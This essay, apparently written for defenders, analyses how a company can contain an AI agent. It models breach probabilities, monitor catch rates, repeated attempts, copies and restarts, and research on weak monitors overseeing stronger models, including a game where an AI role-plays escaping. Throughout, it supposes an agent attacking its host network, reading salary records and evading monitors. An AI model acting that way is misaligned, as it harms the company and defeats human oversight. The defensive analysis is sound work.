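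The jump matters less to a company whose agent already succeeds often. In the payroll example, the agent read a record in 60% of attempts with the monitor off, so a better agent could at most raise that to 100%. If the monitor still let through one in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the breach rate would rise from 6% to 10%. It would rise further only if the new agent were also better at avoiding the monitor. Irregular's tests suggest that the ability to carry out attacks and the ability to avoid monitors can develop separately. On tasks that measure evasion, GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%.

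## What security economics says about cost and effort

A company can prepare for a more capable agent by finding and fixing flaws before the agent finds them. How much this lowers the breach rate depends on how often the two sides find the same flaws and on what the search costs each side. Researchers have studied both questions for more than twenty years, mostly for human attackers.

### One flaw against ten thousand

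The best-known argument that attackers have the advantage comes from Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*. Anderson imagines a large product such as Windows 2000 with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and can spend 1,000 hours a year looking for bugs. Brian, who has to stop him, benefits from 10 million hours of testing a year.

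With a million bugs to find, a tester comes across one every 1,000 hours on average. The results after a year are:

- Paddy finds 1,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1 bug.
- Brian finds 10,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10,000 bugs.
- The chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug is 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1%.

The paper's figures of 100,000 bugs and 10% are both ten times what its own inputs give. This error makes Anderson's case look weaker than it is. In the paper, Brian finds Paddy's bug after ten years, but with the correct figures he would need about 69 years for a 50% chance of finding it.

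The argument holds only if there are many flaws and different testers find different ones. Anderson considers three conditions that might help the defender. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy needs 100 volunteers, but together they still do only a hundredth of Brian's work. A single repair, such as a better compiler, might remove a whole class of flaws. Or the security-critical part of the system might be small enough for defenders to find all its flaws. Anderson thought this last condition unlikely for commercial platforms, because it would make applications harder to write. A company containing an AI agent has more freedom to keep that part small, since it chooses which programs the agent can reach.

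Every bug in the example is also equally hard to find. If 5,000 of the million bugs were instead so easy that they accounted for half of all discoveries, Paddy would still find one bug a year, but the chance that Brian had found it too would rise from 1% to 32%. The size of the attacker's advantage therefore depends on how much the two searches overlap, which researchers can measure.

Some newer models of attacker advantage omit this step. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* describes its probabilities as plausible values based on practitioners' experience rather than measurements.

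### How often two searchers find the same flaw

RAND's 2017 study used a collection of *zero-days*, flaws unknown to the software's maker. CyberScoop reports that other people had discovered about 5.7% of a given stockpile after one year and 40% after 14 years. If the yearly chance of discovery had stayed at 5.7%, the 14-year figure would have been 56%. Rediscovery seems to slow, as it would if some flaws were much easier to find than others.

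In RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon defines the collision rate to count only flaws that someone else both discovered and disclosed. It leaves out any flaw that a second attacker found and kept secret, so the true overlap is higher. But repairs usually follow disclosure, so the lower figure is the relevant one for a defender who relies on the public to find flaws. RAND also found, according to Flashpoint, that an average of 6.9 years passed between a zero-day's private discovery and its public disclosure. Estimates of the collision rate for other collections of flaws, including those in browsers and phones, run to 15% or 20% a year. Even at those rates, an attacker's flaw will probably still work a year later.

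AI searchers find the same flaws much more often, at least when the flaws are easier. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small, cheap models on 95 real flaws that an AI system from AISLE, the researchers' company, had already found in open-source software. The models made four passes over the files containing each flaw, without any description of it. The best model found 65 of the 95.

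When the models also had an AI-written briefing on the code, all ten found the same 21 flaws and all ten missed the same 11. If their successes had been independent, fewer than one flaw would be expected in each group. Most of the 21 flaws were in JavaScript or PHP, and nine of the 11 were in C, the language of much basic infrastructure software. The test probably overstates the overlap in ordinary use, because the models knew which files to examine and every flaw was one that an AI system could find.

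But a weaker model may miss flaws that a stronger one finds. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models 18 attempts each to find six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos. GPT-5.5 succeeded five times, Claude Opus 4.7 once and Kimi K2 never. Six flaws is a small sample, but the result suggests that if a company scans its network with a weaker model than the agent, it will remove many flaws the agent would have found and leave the ones that only the agent can find. Anderson's pessimism applies better to the flaws that remain.

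Using several models together finds slightly more flaws than using the best model alone, but the larger benefit is lower cost. Simecek and colleagues calculate that one pass from each of the four leading models would find 68 flaws on average, compared with 65 for four passes by the best model. Twelve passes split between three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, about half the cost of the best model's four passes.

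### Total effort, the weakest link and the best shot

Finding flaws is only one part of containment, and extra effort has a different effect in other parts. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian distinguishes three cases, using the defence of a city as an example.

| Case | What protects the city | Similar containment measures |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | One wall, whose strength depends on the builders' combined work | Searching for flaws; reading through activity logs |
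| Weakest link | One wall, which is only as good as its lowest point | Passwords, permissions and repairs on every machine the agent can reach |
| Best shot | Several walls, of which only the highest matters | Several barriers across the same route, each able to stop the agent |

In Varian's model, a system becomes more reliable as more people join if their efforts add up, but less reliable if it depends on the least careful person. In this weakest-link case, that person is whoever has the least to gain from security relative to its cost. In a company, this could be the team that owns an old test server with nothing valuable on it. The team would lose little if an agent took over the server, but the agent could use it to get closer to the salary records. Varian's remedy is a standard of care that everyone has to meet, which here would mean minimum security requirements for every machine the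 agent can reach.

Removing links can take less effort than strengthening them. If an agent can reach 20 servers and each has an independent 1% chance of containing a flaw the agent can exploit, the chance that at least one does is 18%. Limiting the agent to 10 servers lowers this to just under 10% without repairing any of them.

The best-shot case is too pessimistic about barriers that fail for different reasons. If one barrier misses 10% of attacks, another misses 20%, and their failures are independent, the two together miss only 2%. But if every attack that gets past the better barrier also gets past the other, the two together still miss 10%.

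### Waiting to see which link breaks

A defender who doesn't know which link is weakest may waste money strengthening the wrong ones. Böhme and Moore (2010) argue that it can be rational to leave some links unprotected, see which one attackers use, and then fix it. They call this pattern the *iterated weakest link*.

The model has 25 possible attacks on an asset worth $1 million, and each successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The attacker knows what every attack would cost and uses the cheapest one still open if it is profitable. The defender has only estimates of those costs. In the results below, a *static* defender must choose all defences at the start, while a *dynamic* one can add more after each round.

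| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defender | Defences at the start | Rounds with an attack | Return on security spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | Static | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% |
| 1 | Dynamic | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| 4 | Static | 0 | 100% | – |
| 4 | Dynamic | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| 8 | Static | 0 | 100% | – |
| 8 | Dynamic | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

At an uncertainty of 1, the dynamic defender suffers more than twice as many attacks as the static defender but gets a much better return. At 4 or more, the static defender buys no defences, because no set chosen in advance is worth its price. Böhme and Moore conclude that some of the breaches in the news may be side effects of a sensible strategy. They add that the model counts only the defender's own losses, so waiting may still be bad for everyone else.

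The strategy works only if the defender can afford each breach. At an uncertainty of 1, waiting adds attacks in 3.7% of rounds. At $25,000 per attack, that costs an average of $925 per round. If one breach destroyed the whole $1 million asset and the attack rates stayed the same, the added cost would be $37,000 per round, out of the $50,000 the asset earns. When a breach is intolerable, for example because the agent could copy secret data that nobody can get back, the defender has no later round in which to apply the lesson. The defender also learns nothing from a breach that goes unnoticed.

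A new model needs the test on a copy of the network anyway, and that test gives a containment team much of the benefit of waiting without this risk, as long as the records in the copy are invented. The team can see which link breaks first and repair it. A copy is less useful if it leaves out old servers or forgotten accounts, since those are likely places for the weakest link.

### Attacks that do not pay

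*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) examines why most internet users haven't been hacked, as they should have been if security always depended on the weakest link. It argues that attackers who target people in bulk need to profit on average, counting the attempts that fail, so they never make many attacks that would work. For example, knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

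In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) treats an attack as profitable when E{G} − C > 0, where E{G} is the average gain from an attack and C is its cost. The cost includes finding suitable victims and turning access into money. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attacks to make a profit. The attacker must then find visible signs that are 500 times as common among suitable victims as among everyone else. Stolen bank passwords are also hard to profit from because banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers.

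Cheaper attacks weaken this protection. Vauda's *Failure got cheap* summarises a 2025 paper in which Carlini and colleagues argue that criminals can profit from attacking thousands of little-used programs, previously not worth the effort, once AI makes flaws cheap to find and exploit. Crime itself may change more slowly. net.wars' *The Sutton effect* reports that Collier, Hughes and Thomas found AI-written code has so far changed the cybercrime business little.

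### When the defender pays for the attack

Most of the limits that Florêncio and Herley describe don't apply to a contained AI agent. The agent already works inside its target, so it doesn't need to search a population for victims. It may want the data or the access for its own sake rather than to make money. The company pays for its computation, and the threat of arrest doesn't deter it. Herley accepts that the economic argument no longer holds when attacks cost the attacker nothing or the asset is infinitely valuable, in which case the defender can't neglect any defence.

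A short section on adversaries in Varian's paper leads to a similar conclusion. Each side compares the cost of its effort with the value of winning. If the cost is high relative to that value for the attacker and low for the defender, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter it. If the reverse is true, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can while the attacker keeps attacking. An agent whose attempts cost it nothing puts the company in the second situation.

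The company's main response is to limit the agent's effort directly. In Varian's model, each side has a maximum effort, and a company can set the agent's maximum by capping its time and computation. A cap stops the agent even if it would otherwise have continued, which no fine or prison sentence can guarantee. But a cap becomes less useful as attacks get cheaper. On AISI's Zero Energy network, a $200 cap would have stopped at least half of GPT-6 Astra's runs, but at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would have succeeded within it.

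Large legitimate budgets make attacks easier to hide. A $50 attack would add only 1% to the bill of an agent that spends $5,000 a month on permitted work, so a monthly spending cap protects much less than a cap on each task. Neither cap limits computing power that the agent obtains elsewhere. A company that relies on a spending cap should therefore treat any attempt by the agent that succeeds in obtaining outside computing power as a breach.

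Another reply is that detection can replace arrest as a burden on the attacker. Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, describes the intruder's dilemma in economic terms, with staying hidden taking time and skill. An agent with a capped budget has less left for the attack if it uses some of that budget to hide. The prospect of shutdown may also deter an agent that needs to keep running to achieve its aims, but a company can't count on that without knowing what those aims are. Gaynor also warns that defenders who overestimate their ability to detect attacks give the attacker an advantage, and a company whose monitor is weaker than its agent could easily make that mistake.

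### What it costs to find and repair a flaw

The final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025 provides some of the best data on defenders' costs. Seven teams' AI systems spent about 143 hours finding and patching planted flaws in open-source software without human help. Together they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) originally gave the total as 70 and was later corrected. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for flaws of this kind.

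DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task. According to Carney's slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, a completed task could be a patch, a proof that a flaw exists, an assessment of someone else's report or a bundle linking these together, so $152 is not the average cost of a patch. The slides list total spending of $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. That total comes to about $6,600 for each of the 54 patched flaws, planted and real. One team working alone would probably have paid less per flaw, because the seven teams often patched the same ones.

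A patch can also pass every automatic test and be wrong. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, gave two AI repair tools a working proof of each of the 63 flaws. The tools produced 110 patches that passed the automatic checks, but human reviewers rejected 46 of them (42%). Some of the rejected patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause, and others stopped the crash but changed what the program did. The language models cost $341, and the review took two person-weeks. At $60 an hour, the rate for a professional in the university penetration test, two 40-hour weeks would cost $4,800, 14 times as much as the models.

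The teams' own patches varied even more. Zhang and colleagues put accuracy at 84% for the winner, Team Atlanta, and 23% for the least accurate team they report. Reliability also had a large effect on the ranking, because the second- and third-placed systems both stopped working partway through the final. An ordinary automated testing tool, run under laboratory conditions, found 34 of the 63 flaws by itself. A company may therefore gain more from running simple tools reliably across its whole network than from buying the most advanced system.

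Finding flaws has since become very cheap in some settings. The models in *HoF-Bench* found 70 flaws for $66, or less than $1 each, although they were told which files to examine and didn't have to prove or repair anything. GPT-5.5's five successes on the harder Mythos-linked flaws cost about $12 each. Checking the results has not become as cheap. With the briefing, the models in *HoF-Bench* reported an average of 4.1 separate problems for every known flaw they found. If a professional charged $60 an hour and took an hour to check each report, confirming one known flaw would cost about $246, hundreds of times as much as finding it. Some of the other reports may also have described real flaws, so not all of that money would be wasted.

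Attackers benefit from the same fall in AI prices and can skip most of the checking that defenders have to do. An attacker can try a suspected flaw and move on if it fails, while a defender has to repair it without breaking the service and then install the repair everywhere. Cheaper AI therefore favours the defender most when people have already automated testing and installing repairs.

### How many repairs halve the breach rate

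Suppose the payroll company's network has 18 flaws that would let the agent reach the salary records, and the agent has an independent 5% chance of finding each one in a single attempt with the monitor off (all numbers are invented). The chance that it finds at least one is 1 − 0.95^18, or 60%, as in the earlier example. To halve that chance, the company has to remove 11 of the flaws, which leaves seven and a chance of 1 − 0.95^7, or 30%. If the monitor still lets through one in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the breach rate with the monitor on falls from 6% to 3%.

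Removing half the flaws cuts the breach rate by less than half, because the agent sometimes finds two or more flaws in one attempt and needs only one. The gap is larger when the starting breach rate is higher.

| Breach rate before repairs, monitor off | Share of flaws to remove to halve it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51% |
| 60% | 61% |
| 95% | 78% |
| 99% | 85% |

If the company searches as efficiently as the agent and repairs everything it finds, halving the 60% rate takes about 18 times as much searching as one attempt, or roughly $900 at $50 per attempt. Lowering the rate to 1% takes about 88 times as much, or $4,400. These are small sums for most companies. Anderson's Brian is in a hopeless position because he has to find one particular flaw among a million, whereas the company faces only 18 flaws and just has to make the agent less likely to succeed.

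The count matters less when some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose the agent finds one of the 18 flaws in half of its attempts and has a 20% chance of finding at least one of the other 17. The starting rate is still 60%. Repairing the easy flaw lowers it to 20%, while repairing all the others lowers it only to 50%. A company that reports how many flaws it has fixed, without testing the agent again, could be in either position.

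Bad patches raise the number of repairs needed. If 42% of patches left the flaw open and nobody checked them, the company would have to patch about 19 flaws to close 11, which is more than the 18 that exist.

Blind spots are harder to fix by spending more. In *HoF-Bench*, all ten models together missed nine of the 45 flaws in C code, even with the briefing and four passes each. If the payroll company's scanner can't recognise nine of the 18 equally findable flaws, the agent's success rate with the monitor off won't fall below 37%, however long the scanner runs. To halve the original rate, the company would have to use a stronger scanner, reduce what the agent can reach, or catch more of the agent's attempts.

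## How repeated attempts add up

A flaw that the company's scanner can't detect stays open for every later attempt by the agent. An agent that works all year gets many chances, so even a low success rate per attempt can add up to a high risk of a breach.

### The compounding formula

Suppose every attempt has the same probability p of causing a breach and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two in a row fail with probability (1 − p)², and n in a row fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The agent causes at least one breach unless all n attempts fail:

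P(at least one breach in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of causing a breach, the chance of at least one breach is 9.6% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. An agent that made one attempt every working day would reach 100 attempts in about five months and 300 in about 14.

Multiplying p by the number of attempts gives almost the same answer for 10 attempts (10%) but an impossible 300% for 300. The product is still a useful upper limit because it holds even when attempts affect each other. If each of 10 attempts has a 1% chance of success beforehand, the chance that at least one succeeds can't exceed 10%.

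### When some networks never fall

The formula requires the success rate for one particular network, and using an average over many networks can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose half of all networks have a 2% chance of being breached on each attempt and the other half can't be breached. The average success rate is still 1%, so the formula gives a 95% chance of a breach within 300 attempts. But after 300 attempts on each network, only about 50% would have been breached, including nearly all the vulnerable ones.

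Failed attempts help a company find out which kind of network it has. After 100 failures, the probability that its network is vulnerable drops from 50% to 12%, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds from 1% to 0.23%.

In the general case, each network has its own rate, drawn from a *beta distribution*. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average rate is α/(α + β), and for a given average, smaller parameters mean that networks differ more. The number of breaches then follows the *beta-binomial distribution*:

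P(k breaches in n attempts) = C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed, and B is the beta function, which statistical software can calculate. The chance of at least one breach needs only multiplication:

1 − [β/(α + β)] × [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + n − 1)/(α + β + n − 1)]

Each fraction is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all the earlier ones failed. The fractions get closer to 1 because a network that has survived many attempts is probably hard to breach.

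All the rows below have an average success rate of 1% per attempt.

| How networks differ | Breached after 100 attempts | Breached after 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All have a 1% rate | 63% | 95% |
| Rates vary moderately (α = 1, β = 99) | 50% | 75% |
| Half have a 2% rate, half never fall | 43% | 50% |
| Most rates are near zero, a few are high (α = 0.1, β = 9.9) | 22% | 29% |
| 1% always fall, the rest never do | 1% | 1% |

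With a beta distribution, extra attempts also bring smaller gains. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that when n is large, the chance that all n attempts fail falls in proportion to n^−α. Doubling the number of attempts halves that chance if α is 1, but lowers it by only 7% if α is 0.1.

Estimating α and β takes at least two runs on each network, because a single run gives only the average. If the first run succeeds, the second succeeds 1% of the time in the table's top row, 2% in the next two, 10% in the fourth and always in the last. Two runs can't distinguish the second row from the third, although their totals differ by 25 points after 300 attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to fit a beta distribution to the measured rates of separate problems and average the compounding formula over that distribution.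 Such a forecast depends heavily on the hardest networks, where a few failed runs can't distinguish a rate of 1% from zero.

### Do real attempts behave this way?

Repeated runs of the same tasks show how far off the simple formula can be. McGrath (2026), in *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security*, ran small AI models up to 100 times on each of several hacking challenges. One model succeeded in 780 of 800 runs on eight challenges and in none of 256 runs on three harder ones. McGrath had chosen settings that make a model's answers more repeatable, which probably made the contrast larger.

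Two studies of other kinds of work found a similar split. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did 50 computer-use tasks five times each. It succeeded all five times on 42 tasks, four times on two, and never on six. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) includes three runs of an agent on a set of website tasks, with no memory between runs.

| Source | Runs per task | Average success per run | Solved at least once, if all tasks were alike | Solved at least once, measured |
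|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath | 56–100 | 71% | over 99.9% | 73% |
| *cua-speedrun* | 5 | 87% | over 99.9% | 88% |
| *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* | 3 | 55% | 91% | 65% |

The beta-binomial does much better on the website tasks. With α = 0.22 and β = 0.18, it predicts that the agent solves 65% of tasks at least once and 44% every time. The measured figures were 65% and 43%. For ten runs, it predicts that the agent solves 74% at least once, whereas the simple formula gives more than 99.9%.

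Retries help more when tasks are close to the limit of a model's ability. *AgentLens* (2026) deliberately used a mid-range model, running it five times on each of 32 coding scenarios. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that newer models tend to be more consistent on the tasks they can do, including cyber tasks. A stronger agent may therefore gain less from trying again, because it has already succeeded at the tasks it can do.

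For cyber tasks, Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena* has the broadest set of repeated runs. Wiz, a cloud security company, tests 57 pairings of a model and its software, with three runs of up to 1,000 seconds on each of 327 challenges. The lowest-ranked pairing succeeds in 39% of runs, so the simple formula predicts at least one success in three runs on 77% of challenges. But the pairing's success rate varies across the four categories of challenge, from 14% on code flaws to 77% on flaws in the interfaces between programs. Applying the formula to each category and averaging the results lowers the prediction to 68%. Accounting for differences between challenges in the same category would lower it further.

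The arena originally reported only the best of three attempts. Wiz's *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena* explains that practitioners often retry and act on the best result. A best-of-three score is hard to convert into a success rate per attempt. A score of 70% could mean a 33% chance of success per attempt on every challenge, or certain success on 70% of challenges and certain failure on the rest.

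Results can still vary a good deal between runs against the same target. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which AI penetration testers were run three times on three practice applications with 108 known flaws. Combining the three runs nearly doubled the share of flaws that one setup found. If all flaws were equally hard to find and the runs were independent, combining three runs would more than double any single-run share below 38%. False reports also accumulated across the runs, and for one setup this outweighed the benefit of finding more flaws.

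Chance also affected results on AISI's simulated networks. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview finished a second range in three of ten attempts. That range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. At a 30% rate, three independent attempts would give a 66% chance of at least one breach. The compounding formula is therefore reasonable for one network if the rate comes from tests on that network, but not if it comes from a benchmark average.

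### The race between success and detection

So far, the agent has been able to keep trying until it succeeds. Now suppose the company stops it for good the first time the monitor catches it. Each attempt ends in a breach with probability s, in a catch with probability c, or in neither. Attempts that end in neither only delay the outcome, so the agent's chance of ever causing a breach is the share of decisive attempts that it wins:

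P(ever causing a breach) = s / (s + c)

If an agent has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt (s) and a 10% chance of being caught (c), its chance of ever succeeding before it is caught is s/(s + c), or about 9%. Without detection, the same agent would eventually succeed. Most of the risk comes early, because the chance of success within n attempts is s/(s + c) × [1 − (1 − s − c)^n], which is 6.3% after 10 attempts and 8.2% after 20.

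The total stays below 1% only if c is more than 99 times s. Since the two can't add up to more than 100%, this is impossible if s is above 1%. In the payroll example, s is 6% and c is 54%, so the agent's chance of ever reading a salary record is 10%. Even a monitor that caught every failed attempt would leave a 6% chance, because the agent could succeed on its first try.

Differences between networks matter less when a monitor can catch the attacker, because it usually does so before the attacker has made enough attempts for the differences to add up. If c is 10% everywhere, half the networks have an s of 2% and the other half can't be breached, the average chance of a breach is 8.3%. That is close to the 9% for identical networks with an s of 1%.

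Differences in the catch rate are much more dangerous. Suppose s is always 1%, but half of agents stick to a method that the monitor catches 20% of the time and half to one that it never catches. The average catch rate is still 10%. After 300 attempts, about 5% of the first group and 95% of the second have caused a breach, or 50% of all agents. A company that knew only the average would have expected 9%.

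### Copies and restarts

Companies often run several copies of an agent. If ten copies work independently, and catching one does not stop the others, a 1 in 11 (about 9%) chance of each ever causing a breach gives a 1 − (10/11)^10, or about 61%, chance that at least one does. With eight copies, the chance is already above 50%. To keep it below 1% with ten copies, c would have to be about 995 times s.

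Restarting an agent each time it is caught has the same effect. An agent restarted nine times has ten chances to win the race, so its total chance of winning is also 61%. This could easily happen if staff treat each alarm as a mistake and put the agent back to work.

Stopping every copy as soon as one is caught removes most of the added risk. If the copies take turns, the total risk stays at 9%, however many there are. If all ten try at the same time and are stopped only after they finish, it is 14%.

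Copies of one model are also unlikely to be fully independent, since they have the same skills and face the same monitor. If they always succeeded or failed together, ten copies would be no more likely to cause a breach than one. The 61% is therefore a high estimate for identical copies that don't communicate. Copies that share what they learn could exceed 61%, because each could start where another left off.

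### Learning and patching

The compounding formula also assumes that a failed attempt leaves the problem unchanged. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that the usual measure of success over several tries was designed for code generation, where a failed program has no effect on the next one. But a failed attack can leave the agent with a password or a map of the network, or prompt the company to make repairs.

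Even slow learning can make a breach much more likely. Suppose s starts at 1% and rises by half a percentage point after every attempt, while c stays at 10%. The agent's chance of ever causing a breach is then 27%, compared with 9% if s stays at 1%.

Tests that let a model submit several answers to the same problem give some evidence of learning between attempts. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extra submissions on a set of expert exam questions raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it wasn't. On a set of software tasks, the gain was 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback made no significant difference on the three other benchmarks, and the cyber tests didn't compare the two conditions. An agent attacking a network usually gets feedback, because it can see whether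 a login worked.

Once an attack has worked, an agent that remembers it may be able to repeat it at will. In CyberArena, for example, most agents that lost a flag in one round lost one again in the next. A company that discovers a breach should therefore not apply the old success rate to the next attempt until it has closed the route.

Patching, by contrast, lowers s, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose there is no monitor, s starts at 1%, and repairs after each attempt lower it by a tenth of its current value. The total chance of a breach levels off at about 9.5%, compared with 95% after 300 attempts on an unrepaired network. But the company can respond only to attempts it notices, and it must find the cause each time. Conde and colleagues did not test agents with memory between runs or targets that changed through patching, so their study can't show whether agents' learning or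 patching has the stronger effect.

The length of each attempt matters too. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Twenty-five short attempts would use as many tokens as one long attempt and, by the simple formula, succeed 72% of the time. But some tasks are impossible in a short attempt. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the testers raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

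Starting over also seems to help newer models less. On command-line tasks, splitting a fixed budget between ten short runs raised the average success rate from 66% to 72%, but lowered it for Claude Opus 4.6. However, many short attempts can become one long attempt if the agent keeps what it saved from earlier ones.

### What a clean test can rule out

If an attacker fails in all of ten attempts, the upper limit on its true success rate is 26% at 95% confidence, because an attacker with that rate would still fail all ten 5% of the time. For n failures in n attempts, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is above 30.

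| Independent runs without a breach | Highest rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At any of these limits, the agent would have a 95% chance of at least one breach in the next n attempts. A test with no breaches is therefore weak evidence of security over a period in which the agent could make as many attempts as the testers did. A less pessimistic calculation assumes that, before the test, every breach rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely. The chance of at least one breach in the next n attempts is then just under 50%, whether n is 10 or 300. Staff who have good reason to think their network is secure could start with a lower estimate, but they would need other evidence to support it.

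A long run of failures can also mean that the test is broken. McGrath removed two challenges after 236 failed runs because no model could have passed them with the tools and target provided. A containment team can guard against this by planting a known flaw in a copy of the network and checking that the test records a breach when someone exploits the flaw.

Repeated runs may also contain less information than their number suggests. *The Fly That Stopped* (2026) describes a trial, with three runs on each of four targets, of a method to stop an automated penetration tester from repeating itself. Counting every run separately gave a significant result (p = 0.002). But on three of the targets, all three runs gave identical results, and counting each target once raised the p-value to 0.125. The researchers decided to count targets instead of runs in the follow-up.

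The same problem affects estimates across networks. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated 20 tasks of varying difficulty with 20 runs each. Treating all 400 runs as independent made the margin of error for the average success rate almost three times too small, because the runs provided only as much information as about 47 independent ones. More runs on the same 20 tasks would improve the estimate for those tasks but add little information about others. A company that wants to know about one network can run every test on it, but a supplier making a claim about all its customers' networks needs to test many of them.

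The catch rate, c, determines how much testing a company needs to show that an agent's chance of ever causing a breach is below 1%. If c is 10%, s must be no more than about 0.1%, and showing this takes roughly 3,000 clean runs, or $150,000 at $50 per run. If c is 90%, s can be as high as 0.9%, and about 330 clean runs are enough, costing $16,500.

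## Watching a stronger agent with a weaker monitor

An attack counts as caught only if it is both spotted and stopped before the breach, and real organisations often manage only one of the two. In 2022, a red team from CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, tested a large organisation with mature security. The staff never noticed the team, even when it tried to trigger a response, but an extra login check kept the team out of one target system. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes another test, in which staff found evidence of the first intrusion but did not act on it promptly, and the red team took over the organisation's whole domain, the system that controls its accounts and permissions.

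If a monitor spots 95% of attacks and the response arrives in time for half of those, together they stop only about 48% of attacks. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews actions after the agent has taken them. Such a monitor can limit the damage and prevent a second breach, but it often can't prevent the first.

If the intruder's dilemma holds, a skill gap may matter less for detecting an attack than for carrying one out, and a fixed rule against opening the payroll server works however clever the agent is. But the gap may also matter more, because a weak monitor can have a full record of an action and still fail to identify its purpose.

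### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues used four games to measure how quickly each role improves with general ability. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. In their model, a role rating stays flat until an AI is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line, then levels off. A slope of 0.5 on the rising part means 100 more points of general ability add 50 points to the role rating.

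| Game | Overseen model's task | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated oversight success, 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide its identity from five villagers | Vote out the hidden player | Both improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argue for an assigned answer | Judge which debater is right | Only judges improve | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Add a hidden flaw to a program | Decide whether the program has one | Overseen models improve much faster | 10.0% |
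| Wargames | Role-play an AI trying to escape | Role-play the monitor | Only monitors improve | 9.4% |

The slopes determine what happens when a company upgrades both models. Suppose the agent's role rating rises by one point for each point of general ability and the monitor's by 0.2. If both gain 200 general points, the gap in general ability stays the same, but the agent's role rating gains 160 points on the monitor's. Backdoor Code has this worrying pattern, but the stronger models' advantage there came from producing working flaws more often. Overseers were no more likely to miss a working flaw if a stronger model had written it. That fits Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra improved at attacking but hardly at all at avoiding monitors.

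The success rates in the table are uncertain because they were calculated for a 400-point gap, while the general ratings of the 14 models in the experiments span only 274 points. The rates also describe a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and oversight must succeed at every link. Engels and colleagues chose the number of links that gave the highest success rate. A single link was one of the options, so direct oversight across the whole gap would do no better. The 51.7% for debate is barely above the 50% that a judge would get by guessing.

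The games are artificial and the models are old. The strongest was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, and the overseen models misbehaved because they were instructed to. In Wargames, another AI model narrated the story and decided whether the escape had worked, so the result depends on its judgment of what was plausible. The slopes show that the two roles can improve at different speeds, but I would not use the 9.4% or the 51.7% in an estimate for a real network.

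### Newer tests of weak overseers

Later debate experiments give mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger models' answers to coding and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them.

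Debate helped human judges more reliably than AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance (p = 0.068). By design, about half of the human judges started with a mistaken view of the topic, so they had more room to improve.

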